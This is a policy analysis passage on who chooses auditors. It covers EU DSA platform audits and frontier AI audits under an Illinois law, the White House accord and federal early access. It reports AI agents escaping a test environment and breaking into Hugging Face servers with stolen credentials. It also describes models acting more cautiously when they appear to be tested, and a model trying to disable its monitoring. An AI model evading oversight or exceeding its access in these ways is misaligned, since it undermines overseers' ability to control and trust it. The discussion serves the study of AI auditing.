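The DSA market is small enough to inspect. With 23 reports, as in the second round, a 20% sample would mean re-examining about five a year. If inspectors recognised leniency in half of the lenient audits they re-examined, each lenient audit would have a 10% chance of being exposed. In the example above, leniency is profitable when that chance is below 15% under a ten-year limit on reappointment, or below about 3% under a three-year limit. A 10% chance would therefore deter leniency under the three-year limit but not under the ten-year one. Combining inspections with rotation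 can deter leniency even if neither is enough by itself.

The inspectors would face the same vague law as the auditors. They could easily show that a firm had tested too few complaints, but to criticise it for accepting a 60-day benchmark, they would have to decide what "timely" means. Their decisions could gradually become the common standards that the DSA lacks. This would give the inspecting body a good deal of power over the law's meaning. The body would also have to compete with the audit firms for experts.

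Outside researchers can provide a further check. Hartmann and colleagues want academics, journalists and civil society groups to audit AI systems without a contract with the company, so that it can't choose or pay them. But these outside auditors usually have little access to data and models, and they tend to look for particular harms, such as racial bias. They can expose mistakes in a yearly audit of every duty, but they can't replace it.

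### Choice and discretion need different remedies

Most of these reforms would limit a platform's power over its auditor but leave the auditor as free as before to decide what counts as compliance.

| Remedy | Effect on the platform's choice of auditor | Effect on the auditor's discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment or appointment by a regulator | Removes it | None |
| Approval by a regulator | Narrows it | None |
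| Pooled fees | Removes control over pay, but not the choice itself | None |
| Shorter rotation | Limits reappointment, but not the choice of the next firm | None directly, though a new firm may question old benchmarks |
| Public reasons for a change | Makes a suspicious change more awkward | None |
| Licensing and inspection | Limits it to licensed firms | Narrows it if inspectors also judge the benchmarks |

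In the example with four honest auditors, clearer criteria that halve the auditors' typical error help more than random assignment. A failing platform that still chooses its auditor then has a 9% chance of passing, compared with 16% under random assignment alone and 2% under both reforms. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and clearer criteria would help less if auditors knowingly ignored them, as many in Gujarat did despite precise pollution limits.

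### What the Commission is reviewing

The Commission has not proposed any of these remedies in its current review of the DSA. It opened a call for evidence on 4 December 2026. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several subjects for the evaluation, including complaint handling, out-of-court disputes and codes of conduct, but does not mention independent audits or Article 37. The list is not exhaustive, though, and anyone can raise audits before the call closes on 22 January 2027.

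The Commission's earlier review, from November 2025, did not deal with the appointment of auditors either. It covered how the Commission designates very large platforms and how the DSA fits with other EU laws, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, a summary by Poland's telecoms regulator, UKE. The Commission said then that it did not intend to reopen the DSA, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission could envisage a far-reaching simplification of digital legislative framework*.

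The Commission could probably revise the Delegated Regulation, which already prescribes the template for audit reports, to require platforms to explain a change of auditor. A shorter limit on reappointment would require amending Article 37, and random assignment almost certainly would too. The Commission aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027, so platforms will probably keep choosing their own auditors for at least the next two rounds.

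## Should frontier AI developers choose their own auditors?

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and its law lets them hire their own auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likens the requirement to the DSA's audits. No audits have been done under the Illinois law yet, so the comparison rests mainly on legal texts and public proposals.

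### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, replaced the bill's earlier text and sets out the audit in detail. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Law firms' summaries of the signed Act match the amendment on the revenue threshold, the yearly audit and the start date.

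Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The amendment defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

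The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer therefore writes most of the compliance benchmarks, as platforms do under the DSA. But the DSA also gives the auditor a legal standard, such as "timely", for judging whether a benchmark is too lax. The Illinois amendment requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but sets no threshold itself, so an auditor who considers a threshold reckless would struggle to report it as a breach.

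This gives developers a reason to write loose frameworks. A developer that makes precise promises about testing risks failing by its own standard, as YouTube did with its four-day deadline. Two provisions of the amendment counter this incentive. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A favourable audit would presumably help a developer show good faith.

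Under the independence rules, the auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The amendment's definitions don't cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an audit firm could also sell advice to the developer. The audit provision has no equivalent of the DSA's 12-month limits on related services or its ten-year cap on reappointment. It also doesn't require a developer to explain a change of auditor to the public, although the developer must explain a weaker framework.

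Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and passages that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what it removed and why. The DSA guarantees regulators the complete report, but the amendment is less clear about what the Illinois authorities receive. One provision gives them the report "with redactions" on request, while another exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests.

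Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can seek. For the smallest company covered, a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of yearly revenue, whereas DSA fines can reach 6% of turnover. A developer therefore has less to fear from a strict report, at least from the state, and less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

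### Other states and the White House accord

Lawyers usually group the Illinois Act with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both of which the law firm Hooper Lundy dates to late 2025. The California and New York laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but neither has an audit requirement like the one in Illinois.

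Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* groups Illinois with California and Virginia, whose measures deal with the auditors themselves. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised legislators on several of the bills. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for "independent verification organizations", the usual American name for private bodies that check AI developers. California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which the coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027.

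Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but will not license those auditors. California will keep a register of auditors, although the coalition says frontier developers will not have to hire one. The two states' rules could still work together, because several leading developers are based in California, and a firm that audits them there to comply with Illinois law may need to be on California's register.

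At federal level, the main commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page accord has four layers:

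1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will have a large say in the criteria for their own audits. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

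Under a separate federal scheme, an executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The order also provides for classified benchmarks for AI models, according to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) counts legislative proposals in Congress among a growing number of calls for outside assessment.

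The table compares the measures that have moved beyond proposals. A dash marks a point that public accounts of the measure leave open.

| | Illinois audit | California's 2026 laws | White House accord | Federal early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding from 2028 | Enacted | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who selects the auditor | Developer | – | Developer | Government has access itself |
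| Who pays | Developer | – | – | – |
| Who sets the criteria | Mostly the developer, in its framework | State working groups | The companies are to develop standards together | Government |
| Are auditors licensed? | No, but they must have relevant expertise | State register | No qualifications defined | Not applicable |
| What is published | Summary and redacted report | – | – | Review framework unpublished as of September 2026 |
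| Must the developer explain a change of auditor? | Not under the audit provision | – | – | Not applicable |

Illinois law and the accord both let the audited company pick its auditor, as the DSA does. The accord specifies less than either law. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An audit firm could even help design a developer's controls and then assess them.

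Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would favour firms like Schellman. The criticism may still be right, and anyone can check it against the accord. Other audit firms also stand to gain business. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) is EY's advice for company boards, published in November 2026. EY already audits services owned by Google and Meta under the DSA, and both companies signed the accord.

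### How an auditor's choices shape a model test

An Illinois audit might involve little or no testing of models. Hooper Lundy describes it as an evaluation of model risks, safety controls and mitigation measures, while Latham & Watkins calls it a compliance audit. An auditor could complete a compliance audit by reading the developer's test records and checking that managers followed the framework. The amendment requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but the journalist Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no agreed standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Accountants would probably fall back on their general assurance standards, which EY used to justify relying on its clients' definitions.

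An auditor who tests a model must first decide which capabilities to test. The three kinds of catastrophic incident in the amendment call for different specialists, and a firm with excellent cybersecurity staff may know little about biology. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko about auditing around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team. If the developer has a specialist and the auditor doesn't, Chiodo says, nobody can audit that specialist's work. A developer that knows its weak point can therefore hire a firm with little expertise in that area.

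The tester then has to get the model to show the capability, which AI researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a task when given one plain instruction but succeed when given software tools, more time or several attempts. If the tester stops early, the report will understate what the model can do.

For rare behaviour, the number of trials matters most. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in one task out of 1,000. A tester who runs 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts (0.999¹⁰⁰), while one who runs 3,000 has about a 5% chance. Both could truthfully report how many attempts they saw, but the first tester's report would provide almost no reassurance.

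It also matters which version of a model the auditor examines. A developer may have an internal version with few restrictions, a public version that refuses dangerous requests, and an update a month later. The amendment covers risks from both internal use and public release. But it lets the developer's framework define when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, and several such changes may occur between yearly audits.

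Finally, someone must decide what score is acceptable. If a framework requires extra safeguards when a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, a benchmark in the AI researcher's sense also becomes a compliance benchmark. The score then has legal consequences, although the people who designed the tasks may have meant only to compare models.

Test results can also depend on who the tester appears to be. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the lab, told Krywko that the models adapted their behaviour. The average effects were small, but models were more cautious with people who appeared to work for AI companies. An auditor who tests from inside a developer's offices, on accounts that look like employees' accounts, may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public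 does. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

Chiodo would sample the model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both these samples and evidence about problems that haven't happened yet, and two firms that divide their time differently between the two may reach different conclusions.

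### Two defensible tests, opposite verdicts

An invented example shows how much can depend on the design. A developer's framework promises extra safeguards if a model can break into at least 20 of 100 practice computer networks without human help, but it doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets. The model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt.

The first auditor allows one attempt per network. The model breaks into about five, well below the limit, and the auditor concludes that the developer didn't need the extra safeguards. The second auditor allows ten attempts and counts a network as broken into if any succeeds. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the model breaks into about 40 networks. This auditor concludes that the developer broke its own framework by not adding the safeguards.

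Both designs are reasonable. One attempt is realistic if a failed attack sets off an alarm and the defenders lock the attacker out, while ten are realistic if the attacker can cheaply run the model again without being noticed. The result changes between the fourth attempt, when the expected score is about 19 networks, and the fifth, when it is about 23.

The results also depend on the version tested and the tools used. In the next table, the public version refuses four out of five requests, and specialised hacking tools double the unrestricted version's chance of success.

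| What the auditor tests | Success per attempt | Networks broken into, one attempt each | Networks broken into, ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version, basic tools | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Unrestricted version, basic tools | 5% | 5 | 40 |
| Unrestricted version, specialised tools | 10% | 10 | 65 |

The score ranges from 1 to 65 for what the developer may regard as a single model. Testing the public version makes sense for learning what ordinary customers can do, but the unrestricted version is the right one to test if someone might steal the model or get around its refusals.

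The example assumes that each attempt is independent, which exaggerates the effect of repetition if the model can never break into some of the networks. In the extreme case, the model always breaks into the same five networks and never into the others, so ten attempts give the same score as one. An auditor can show whether this is happening by publishing the results for each network and attempt instead of a single score.

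A better framework would settle the dispute in advance by specifying the version, the tools and the number of attempts. The two auditors would then have to run much the same test. But the developer would have chosen that test, and could have chosen the one in the top left of the table. A fixed test also becomes less useful once the developer can train its model on similar tasks.

A developer can shop for a favorable opinion more easily than a platform can, because it can predict an auditor's verdict much better. It has the model and can run any test an auditor has published before deciding whom to hire. It could learn privately that its model would pass the one-attempt test and fail the ten-attempt test. In this respect, developers are closer than platforms to issuers in the ratings market, who can see a proposed rating before they pay for it.

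Under the Illinois rules, a developer may not need to look for a lenient auditor. It can write a high threshold or an easy test into its framework, and then even a strict auditor would have little to object to. New York's employers could also avoid a bad result without finding a lenient auditor. Choosing the auditor would become more valuable to developers if the state set the thresholds and let the audit firm design the tests.

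### Access and the dispute at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on developers for the model, the documents and the people who can explain them. The Illinois General Assembly's amendment entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. It doesn't expressly mention staff interviews or model testing, whereas DSA auditors have a right of access to staff and test environments. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for the auditor to document a disputed finding.

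Chiodo says auditors "need access to people, primarily," and considers documents a poor substitute for conversation. In Chiodo's view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned this kind of access. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and that METR published a detailed report in late August.

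By 2 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) carried reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

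The researchers gave a different account. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to their joint letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

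The public facts don't settle which account is right, and they don't show that OpenAI influenced METR's findings, since the report came out about a month before news of the dismissals. The greater risk is to the next investigation. A company has to be able to discipline employees who leak secrets, but even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, employees who can't tell which conversations are permitted will say less to an evaluator.

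A clear written agreement on who may speak to the evaluator, and about what, would reduce the problem. With a published agreement like the one DSA auditors sign, outsiders could have checked the researchers' conduct against its terms. An evaluator appointed by a regulator would need the same protection, because it would depend on the same employees for information.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to verify that a slowdown in AI development was real. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

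Chiodo called the plan "extremely naive" and predicted that evaluators who shared an office and Friday drinks with employees would find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University who also directs a consultancy, told Krywko that the set-up was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Embedded evaluators would have the access to people that Chiodo demands, but this access conflicts with the critics' demand that evaluators keep their distance. Rotating individual evaluators between companies might help, although each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

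### Private verifiers, licensed auditors or a public tester

Supporters of private audits point out that there was little checking before. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that backed the bill, says AI companies "grade their own homework". An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework can at least expose broken promises. OpenAI has said that its AI policy now focuses on passing a series of similar state laws. It may want scrutiny, or it may prefer laws that let developers keep control of the thresholds and choose their auditors.

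The case for several competing verifiers is that nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that is critical of many current proposals, grants that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend. If several firms test a model, one may find a danger that another's method misses, but this helps only if someone sees all the results. If each developer hires one firm, the developer can choose among the competing tests while the public gets only one report.

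The Transparency Coalition relies on reputation to keep private auditors honest, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also shows the limits of reputation, because Andersen approved the accounts despite having a great deal to lose, and it faced the consequences only after Enron's failure had exposed those accounts. For a frontier model, the event that exposes a bad audit might be the catastrophe the audit was supposed to help prevent.

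Others want a licensed profession. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column on the Illinois law, objects that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist". California's register and Virginia's study are first steps towards creating one. But a licence does not certify the test an auditor uses, so one licensed firm could still allow one attempt and another ten. California's working groups may therefore matter more than its register, if their standards cover test design.

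The accounting profession has begun to adapt on its own. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA (the American accountants' association) and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. Quarterly tests would catch more model updates than a yearly audit. Desai also warns that expensive assurance could shut out smaller developers, so any licensing scheme would have to keep assurance affordable.

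A government tester would remove the developer's choice of auditor. Federal early access comes closest to this in the United States. Its secrecy has some justification, because a developer can't train a model to pass a classified test, and publishing a test for help with biological weapons might itself be dangerous. But outsiders can't tell whether secret criteria are strict or whether officials apply them equally. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller labs have complained about the private rulebook. In September, a coalition of policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework for reviewing models, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The government could meet much of this criticism by publishing its thresholds and general methods while keeping the test questions secret.

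The most basic objection is that any of these systems could examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's hiring law, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois amendment is narrow in a different way because it focuses on catastrophic risks. Even a fully independent auditor could therefore find full compliance at a developer whose chatbot gives individual users dangerous medical advice.

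Developers shouldn't be free to choose their auditors, because they can too easily predict the results of different tests. But removing that choice would achieve little in Illinois while developers also write the thresholds. Before having auditors appointed independently, the state could require each framework to specify the model version, tools, number of attempts and passing score, and let a public body reject inadequate tests.

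Model tests also suit back-checks like those Gujarat used for pollution readings, because a second tester can run the same tasks on the same version of a model. The amendment's audit provision would need two changes to make this practical. It requires the developer to keep the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, but doesn't require it to keep the version of the model that the auditor tested. It also lets the developer stop the auditor from keeping copies of the evidence that a second tester would want.
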